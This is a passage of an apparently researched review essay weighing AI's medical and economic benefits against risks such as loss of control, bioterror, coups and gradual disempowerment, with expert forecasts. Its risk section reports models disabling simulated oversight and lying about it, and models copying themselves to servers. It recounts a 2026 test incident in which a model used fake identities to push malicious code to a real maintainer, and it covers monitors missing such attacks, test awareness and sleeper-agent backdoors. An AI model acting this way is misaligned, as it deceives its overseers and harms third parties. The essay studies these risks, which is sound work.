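Medicine matters most to the optimistic case, but evidence comes more slowly there because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients. One example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills people within a few years. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose a protein to block and to design a molecule that would block it.

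*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients with this lung disease took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging because lung capacity normally only declines in this disease. But each group had fewer than 20 patients and the trial was designed mainly to test safety, so it can't show whether the drug helps people live longer.

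Amodei's timetable for medicine depends on AI-designed drugs working so well that small, quick trials can prove it. An early review, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024), gives that idea only partial support. It found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase of human trials, which mostly tests safety, compared with roughly 40 to 65% of drugs in the past. In the second phase, which begins to test whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, much the same as for other drugs. The samples were small, but the results suggest that AI had become good at designing safe molecules and was no better than people at knowing which biological process to interfere with. Drug development is slow because of the difficulty of finding the right process.

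AI that helps doctors read images and signals has stronger evidence, because a trial can begin as soon as the software exists. The largest trials are in breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which enrolled more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. The product is clearly useful, but it is less certain whether it saves lives, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings are often the dangerous ones. Later results showed 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

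At least one trial of medical AI has found a reduction in deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) reports a trial of nearly 16,000 hospital patients in Taiwan. Software read each patient's heart trace and, for half of the doctors, sent a warning when it rated the patient as high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients whose doctors could receive warnings had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about one death fewer for every 140 patients. The result only just passed the usual statistical test, so other hospitals need to repeat the trial. It is still the kind of evidence the optimistic case requires, and it came from a narrow program, far more primitive than Fable 5.2, that helped by warning doctors in time to act.

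Of the trials described here, only the Taiwanese one has shown an effect on deaths, and none can show that AI has lowered a whole country's death rate. An unlicensed drug can't lower that rate, and a warning system can only if most hospitals install it and their staff respond.

### Productivity, pay and jobs

Studies of work also find larger effects on single tasks than on whole economies. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most. The setting was favourable because the AI could learn what good agents say from the company's thousands of similar conversations.

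AI slowed experienced programmers down in a randomised trial by the research group METR. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly assigned 246 real tasks to be done with or without AI. The 16 developers took 19% longer with it, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. That gap is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. The slowdown is probably out of date, since programming is where AI has improved most. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many developers were unwilling to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. This made the new results hard to interpret, but it suggests that those developers found AI useful.

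Time saved on a task doesn't automatically become income. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked official records of pay and hours to a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in jobs that AI chatbots should affect, such as teaching, accounting and software development. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, and the study ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 1%.

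In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Gains of this size are very hard to detect in national statistics. If half of all workers saved 3% of their time and used all of it to produce more, output would rise by a one-time 1.5%. American output per person normally grows by about 2% a year, and that rate varies with interest rates, oil prices and much else, so a good or bad year for productivity is weak evidence about AI's effect.

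Averages can also hide losses among particular groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. This fits Amodei's warning about entry-level work, although other changes, such as the end of a hiring boom in technology, may explain part of the fall. New jobs are harder to attribute to AI than lost ones, because official records don't show whether an electrician is wiring a data centre or a school.

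### Why some fields are moving faster

Progress has been fastest where a computer can easily judge each attempt and failure does almost no harm. A model can try a proof a million times without hurting anyone. The same is true of games. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Progress is slower when each attempt uses expensive computing time, and slower still when an expert has to read and judge the result. Drug trials are slowest because researchers have to wait to see how a patient's lungs deteriorate, however well the drug was designed.

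This pattern supports the economists who expect scarce tasks to hold back the rest, at least for the next few years. Researchers will probably make discoveries much faster than hospitals and firms can use them. The first large benefits should appear where people can adopt AI without reorganizing an institution, as with a warning on a doctor's screen, which is easier to introduce than a new drug.

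The evidence is a much weaker guide to the early 2030s. Good studies take years to run and publish, so nearly all of the trials and workplace studies tested systems older than those that produced the mathematical results of 2026. They can't show what happens when AI becomes reliable enough for firms to stop checking its work. They also don't test Amodei's claim that much better drugs would need much shorter trials, because the drugs in those trials came from earlier, weaker AI.

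Rentosertib gives a rough idea of how long a proper test might take. Insilico needed about 18 months to go from a target to a molecule ready for further testing, and the results of the 71-patient trial appeared about four years later. If a model designed a perfect drug in one day in December 2026 and testing then took as long as it did for rentosertib, doctors would see comparable results around the end of 2030.

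## How AI could cause irreversible loss, and what tests and incidents show

Slow trials delay AI's benefits, but some of AI's harms could be permanent. The table lists the steps in four routes to irreversible loss and marks the step in each route with the least supporting evidence.

| Route | Steps | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | (1) Training gives a system goals its makers didn't intend. (2) Tests miss them. (3) The system becomes able to defeat attempts to stop it. (4) It uses that ability. | Step 3 |
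| Mass-casualty attack | (1) AI gives an attacker skills they lack. (2) They make a working weapon. (3) It kills on an enormous scale. (4) The survivors never recover. | Step 4 |
| Seizure of power | (1) A small group controls the strongest AI. (2) AI replaces the soldiers and officials it would otherwise need. (3) The group defeats its rivals. (4) AI keeps it in power indefinitely. | Step 3 |
| Gradual disempowerment | (1) AI does most work more cheaply than people. (2) Institutions stop depending on people. (3) They stop serving people. (4) People fail to reverse this while they still can. | Step 4 |

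### Goals that nobody intended

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest case that people could lose control of AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it, and nobody can read the resulting goals from the numbers. Many different goals could produce good behaviour in training, and few of them are what the engineers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and produced people who like sweet food and use contraception. The mismatch mattered little until technology gave people new options. An AI might likewise behave well until it is powerful enough to reach its goals in some other way.

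Such a system could be dangerous without hating anyone, because more resources help with almost any goal and being switched off would prevent it from achieving most of them. Engineers normally remove faults by watching things fail, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a fault in such a system is more like one in a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch. Tests on weaker systems can't reproduce the moment when a system first becomes able to win against humans.

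The comparison with evolution is open to dispute because AI developers, unlike evolution, can to some extent inspect their systems, choose the systems' experiences and start again, though they can only correct faults they notice.

Small experiments show that training can go wrong in the way the argument requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, feedback from human judges made systems better at convincing the judges that the systems' answers were right, but no better at answering correctly.

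For people to be unable to stop an AI system, it would have to mislead its overseers, work alone for long periods and keep running when people tried to shut it down. In laboratory tests, models have done crude versions of some of these things. Some that were told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In another case, researchers presented code to a model as its own, and the model copied it to new servers. Bengio and colleagues found that models usually fail at such things in basic ways or get caught, and concluded that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control.

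That judgment rests on evidence from before December 2025, when agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year later, they often finish jobs that take a day or more. These figures don't measure a trend, because "often" is a looser standard than "reliably", but working alone for a long time is clearly less of an obstacle than it was.

### The July 2026 incident

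The best-documented case of a model attacking real people without being told to has since come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models. In July 2026 it gave seven models hacking challenges on simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' safety filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions by agents against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five.

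In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the challenge. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. A human reviewer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left. The behaviour began on 25 July. General security monitoring detected it on 28 July, and staff shut down every run within an hour.

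UK AISI accepts that its choices contributed to the behaviour. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and faulty instructions in some runs made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. But the behaviour also appeared in runs where the instructions were sound.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it may have attacked because it mistakenly believed the maintainer wasn't real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the moment before the attack in a closed simulation. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue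 the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When they added an explicit order not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, though even 3% is high for violating a direct prohibition. The researchers did not put the order in the instructions, where a developer normally would and where it might carry more weight.

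Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and every clearly bad reason supported carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect the cause is training that favours finishing the task, though they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

The incident supports Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that training can produce priorities nobody chose, but it falls short of what they fear. Mythos 5 went too far in carrying out its assigned task, and the investigation found no sign that it had a long-term plan of its own. The incident also weakens the case for two safeguards. Asking a model whether an act is wrong is a poor way to predict whether it will commit the act. Monitoring can fail too. When Anthropic analysed a similar incident of its own, it found that its monitoring would probably have missed the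 behaviour because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 attempts in a million such tasks, but very few real tasks resemble these.

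Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models do better. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped, but UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognise a test and behave accordingly. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test in only 2% of samples, while its successors did so much more often.

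Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. A search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, found nothing else as serious. The first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access and passed on only 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. In most of the rest, the model probably had no way to reach a real target, so counting incidents as a share of all the transcripts would understate how often they happen when a model can reach one.

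### Attacks with AI's help

A terrorist could cause irreversible loss with help from an AI that has no bad goals of its own. Biology is the greatest worry because a pathogen can spread without further effort from the attacker, and AI already shows much of the relevant knowledge on written tests. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, now well out of date, scored 44%.

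Laboratory results are less alarming. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which 153 novices attempted tasks that model part of the practical work of virology. Some could use AI and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, it suggests that in 2025 a lack of practical skill held novices back more than a lack of information.

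Experts are more worried than that trial would suggest. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who warned that better AI is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. Neither the companies' test results nor the experts' warning measures how much AI helps, and a company may be unable to rule out such help because its test is weak.

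AI has reportedly already been used in real cyberattacks. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. AI's measured hacking skill has also risen quickly. UK AISI found that models completed half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from 10% in early 2024, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the think tank BISI's summary of the assessment by Bengio and colleagues. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to repair their systems first, and nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

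All this bears on whether AI could help someone kill a great many people, but it has very little bearing on whether any survivors could rebuild. An attack could also do lasting damage indirectly, if frightened governments responded with surveillance and emergency powers that they never gave up.

### A few people who no longer need the rest

People who seize power have always needed many others to obey them. The Soviet hardliners who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check by replacing people who might refuse. A head of state could insist that military AI obey him personally. An insider at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its AI, which might spread through every institution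 that used the system. Or a small group could have sole access to an AI much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

Experiments partly support the idea that an AI could have a secret loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to behave normally until they saw a particular cue, then do something harmful. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour from the largest models. However, a fixed response to a cue is much simpler than a loyalty that could guide an AI through months of political manoeuvring, and nobody has shown that such a loyalty is possible.

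A usurper would also want the public to consent, or at least to be confused. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make its claims less accurate. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-written material could match human writing at changing beliefs in experiments, but that manipulation with AI was not yet widespread in the real world. Getting people to change an answer on a questionnaire is also far less than getting them to obey an illegal government. The usurper's opponents can use the same tools, unless the usurper controls which AI people talk to.

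Rivals are the main obstacle to a permanent world regime. America's AI lead over China, about four months, is of little use against a state with nuclear weapons, though it could become decisive if AI greatly speeds up AI research. A coup inside one country requires a much smaller advantage, because the plotters only have to overcome that country's army and courts, which may have no advanced AI. A national coup therefore looks more likely than a global one, but other countries would remain outside the regime's control and might one day help end it.

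Protecting against loss of control can make it easier for someone to use AI to seize power. An AI that reliably follows orders won't attack a stranger's software project on its own initiative, but it would storm a parliament if ordered to. To prevent both, developers would have to build systems that generally obey but refuse orders from anyone trying to seize power illegally, and then persuade governments to buy them.

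### Institutions that stop serving people

People could lose control even if nobody seizes power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies serve people because firms make what people with money want, and most people have money because firms need their work. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. If AI does the work, less money goes to workers, and firms gradually shift production towards whoever or whatever still has money to spend.

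Kulveit and colleagues doubt that citizens would succeed in using the state to correct this, because the firms that profit from replacing workers could spend part of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion. Competition also discourages restraint, since a firm that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't. Young people see less reason to spend years learning a skill that machines may soon have, which makes them even easier to replace.

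In the milder version, people stay rich but have less and less say over what the economy is for. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities even as the economy booms. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough.

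The best evidence that governments are less responsive to people whose taxes they don't need comes from oil-exporting countries. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) examined 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic, partly because their governments could tax people lightly and buy off discontent. This isn't inevitable, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The direct evidence about AI is much thinner. Young workers have fared worse in some jobs exposed to AI, and Bengio and colleagues cite early studies in which people who relied on AI tools thought less critically and trusted the output too readily. Neither finding comes close to showing that institutions have stopped responding to people.

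Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual decline include every kind of feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better. Society in these stories slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often organised against a technology or the way its owners used it. Industrial workers, for instance, won unions and factory laws.

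Those workers, however, could stop the factories by walking out, and people without jobs would have no such leverage. The disagreement is therefore about timing. People still have votes, jobs and seats in every government, and they could use them to secure a share of AI's profits or to keep certain decisions in human hands. Jedlička seems right that people will react, but they may achieve little if they react after losing most of their leverage. He also thinks the expectation of advanced AI alone could set off abrupt social conflict before the technology arrives.

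### How far early signs can go

Researchers can't observe an irreversible catastrophe in time for anyone to use the result, so each finding shows at most that one part of a route to catastrophe exists. How much a finding should change someone's estimate of the risk depends partly on the odds they give the other parts. Suppose someone gives each of the four steps in loss of control a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen. The chance of all four is then about 6%. If the July incident proved the first step beyond doubt, the chance would rise to 12.5%. More incidents of the same kind couldn't raise it further unless they also provided evidence about the later steps.

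Sceptics have reasons to doubt even the first step. Researchers designed the simulated scenarios to bring out bad behaviour and started each with a record of failed attempts. In 89% of samples, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% may reflect how it acts when it treats a situation as unreal. The real incident involved disabled filters and an extremely hard task, and people were able to deal with it. A reviewer refused the code, and UK AISI published an account within a week and has since tightened internet access and monitoring.

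People who take the danger seriously answer that early signs are the only evidence anyone will ever have. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench useless rules by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. UK AISI adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which a more capable agent might overcome.

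That answer is fair, but it can be taken too far. If bad behaviour counts as a warning and good behaviour as a sign that the model had detected that it was being watched, no result could be reassuring. People on both sides should be able to name findings that would change their minds.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of being tested shaped its choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The company said little about how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Researchers could test this by trying to suppress the awareness and running the attack scenarios again. If the rate in those scenarios stayed near zero, that would be good evidence that training had worked, and people worried about the risk should lower their estimates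 of it. If the rate went back towards 60%, sceptics could no longer treat the improvement as reassuring. A model that resisted shutdown for days in ordinary use, with its safeguards on, should worry them even more.

Researchers could repeat the novice biology trial with models from late 2026. A large gain in completed laboratory work would undermine the claim that the need for practical skill still protects us, and another null result in a bigger trial would strengthen it. Auditors could test the risk of secret loyalties by searching for ones that colleagues had planted, without knowing which systems contained them. Gradual disempowerment is the hardest to test, because the decisive evidence would come from politics. It would be reassuring if voters got a government to take a task back from AI despite a real economic cost. The clearest warning would be a country that grew rich on AI revenue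 while it cut services and ignored elections, though its citizens might already have lost the means to act on that warning.

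## What experts and forecasters expect

Tests and incidents reveal particular weaknesses in AI systems, but not how likely very good or very bad outcomes are. Officials and journalists who want those odds usually turn to surveys of experts. Most surveys focus on either the dangers or the benefits, which makes the answers hard to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked the same panel about both.

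*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a project that surveys 339 experts about AI every month for three years. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work at AI companies. LEAP also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

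For many questions, panellists give separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work, which is more than it needs to do to count as advanced AI.

### The same panel on risks and benefits

The table gives the median expert's answers from two Forecasting Research Institute surveys: *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from May and June, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from June and July.

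| Median expert forecast | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

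An AI catastrophe here means that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, or more than 800 million people at today's population. This would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, and the question does not cover disempowerment.

The two columns compare imagined worlds, and faster progress does not explain all of the difference between them. A world that reached the rapid scenario by 2030 might also have weaker regulation or a fiercer race between countries, which could account for some of the extra risk. Panellists' own explanation was that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

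If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance that a catastrophe of this size will happen by 2100 from any cause. Experts typically attribute about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. These shares depend partly on which risks experts count as AI risks. Some panellists thought AI would soon be so involved in every other danger that no catastrophe could be called unrelated to it, while others thought the other dangers were substantial on their own.

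The groups differ more over smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Panellists most often had in mind cyberattacks and faults in critical infrastructure.

They also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index now rates two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expects about the same number in 2040, but gives a roughly 25% chance of at least four if AI progress is rapid. That would require two of today's eight largest democracies to become authoritarian within 14 years.

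The panel is much more cautious about AI's benefits than Amodei, who expects treatments for nearly all natural infectious disease and lifespans of about 150 years within a decade of powerful AI. Even in the rapid scenario, the median expert expects three infections to kill half a million people in 2050 and American life expectancy to reach only 95 by the end of the century. Many panellists blamed poverty and weak health systems for the remaining deaths. Existing drugs already cure most cases of tuberculosis and malaria, so better drugs would do little for people who can't reach a clinic.

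Growth forecasts show a similar gap. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, and the median expert expects 5% in 2050 if progress is rapid. Developing economies, which grew by 4.4% in 2025, would reach only about 6%. Some panellists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, removing the jobs through which poor countries have usually become richer. The median expert gives a one-in-ten chance that developing economies will grow by 11% or more, and even 11% is far below the 20% in Amodei's dream scenario.

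### Why happiness might not follow

The panel expects almost no change in how satisfied people are with their lives, however fast AI advances. The pollster Gallup asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0, the worst life they could have, to 10, the best. The average was 5.44 in 2025. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, and no group's median is above 6.1 in any scenario.

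Panellists noted that the average has barely moved in more than a decade, despite a financial crisis, a pandemic and high inflation. They also expected the rich to keep much of the new wealth, and some foresaw a "crisis in human purpose". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an earlier round, found that 68% of experts and 67% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 51% of superforecasters.

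Life could improve even if the average ladder score stayed flat. If AI makes much better lives possible, people may raise their idea of the top of the ladder as fast as their circumstances improve. The average also includes only the living, so it wouldn't rise if people lived a decade longer at the same level of satisfaction. And the ladder question stops at 2040, while the forecasts of fewer deaths from disease are for 2050 and those of much longer lives are for 2100.

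The panel's answers about the value of AI suggest another explanation. Experts estimated that American chatbot users would want an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. In experiments from 2019, people wanted $8,414 to give up email for a year. People can want a lot of money to give up something they are used to, even if having it doesn't make them happier.

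People who judge a life by its health and length would consider the rapid scenario a great improvement if it avoided catastrophe, while those who judge it by reported satisfaction would see hardly any difference. Forecasts can't settle this disagreement, which is about what makes a life good.

### Economists expect more capable AI and ordinary growth

The institute's study of the American economy included many more economists. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey. All five groups expected annual growth of about 2.5%, slightly above most official forecasts.

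Economists expected AI to keep advancing, on average giving a 39% chance to slow progress by 2030, 47% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress. Even in the moderate scenario, AI can run semi-autonomous laboratories and do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. But Karger and colleagues explain that economists also expected ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of chips and electricity to hold growth back. Several noted that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity.

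The table shows forecasts of annual American growth in the late 2040s. Respondents gave a pessimistic forecast, which they thought growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and an optimistic one, which they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The range runs from the median pessimistic forecast to the median optimistic one.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid |
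|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

An extra percentage point of growth would make the American economy about 25% larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. In the rapid scenario, the median economist also expects the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from about 62% to 55%, with AI responsible for roughly half of the fall, or ten million jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth, as they last did in 1939.

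These are large changes, but 3.5% is surprisingly low for an economy in which machines have been able to surpass people at most mental and physical tasks for at least 15 years. In the scenario, machines also do this work as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Erdil and Besiroglu's model would probably produce far faster growth under those conditions. Respondents were told to consider that laws, habits and practical difficulties might delay the use of AI, so the median economist must expect either very long delays or a few tasks that remain scarce, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

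Disagreement about how capable AI will be explains little of the variation in these forecasts. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) highlights the finding that differences between the scenarios account for only 5.2% of the variance. Most of the rest comes from uncertainty and disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Many economists evidently doubt that growth would explode even if machines could do most jobs. That counts against the idea that Acemoglu and the believers in explosive growth disagree mainly about when machines will reach that point.

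The study's design and sample limit what we can learn from it about extreme outcomes. When Karger and colleagues pooled the forecasts to measure disagreement, they capped growth at 10% so that a few answers wouldn't dominate. A forecast of 30% growth therefore counted the same as a forecast of 10%. The sample was also very selective, since 147 of the 4,866 invited experts (about 3%) completed the survey.

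### What AI researchers said in 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted the best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal what would follow if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

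Across all respondents, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, raised by a minority who gave very large numbers. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran another in 2024. Its *FAQ* on methods, published after the 2023 paper came out in a journal in October 2025, still described the new results as "coming soon". The latest published answers in the series therefore predate nearly all the AI systems that produced the results of 2026.

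Researchers at University College London thought that questions about the probability of extinction hid what most AI researchers cared about. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in summer 2024, and 3,718 of them answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3.4% concerned existential risk, another 4% alignment and control, and 1% disempowerment. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of those surveyed saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw them as roughly equal and 9% saw more risks.

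O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers think of AI as a fairly normal technology. That may be true, but the open question doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher might give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The surveys agree about misinformation. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 possible harms deserved, the spread of false information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme".

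The probability question has the opposite weakness, because people who may never have considered the subject still give a number. The London survey is better for learning what occupies AI researchers, but the older one is better for learning whether they dismiss the danger of extinction, and it shows that most of them don't.

### Why the probabilities differ so much

Estimates of the worst outcomes range from about one in a thousand to one in four. The low end comes partly from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 and partly from a later exercise in which it brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The highest median comes from a February 2026 survey of 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk.

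| Who answered | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the exercise, mainly superforecasters | An existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | The same | 3% |
| AI researchers in 2023 | An extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines surpass people at every task | 5% |
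| LEAP experts in 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| Concerned experts in the exercise | An existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Summit attendees in 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from who answered. People who think the risk is negligible rarely work on reducing it, so few of them will attend a summit on it. One critic of the summit survey added that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their outlook and had circulated essays arguing for particular priorities. Even so, the attendees' answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

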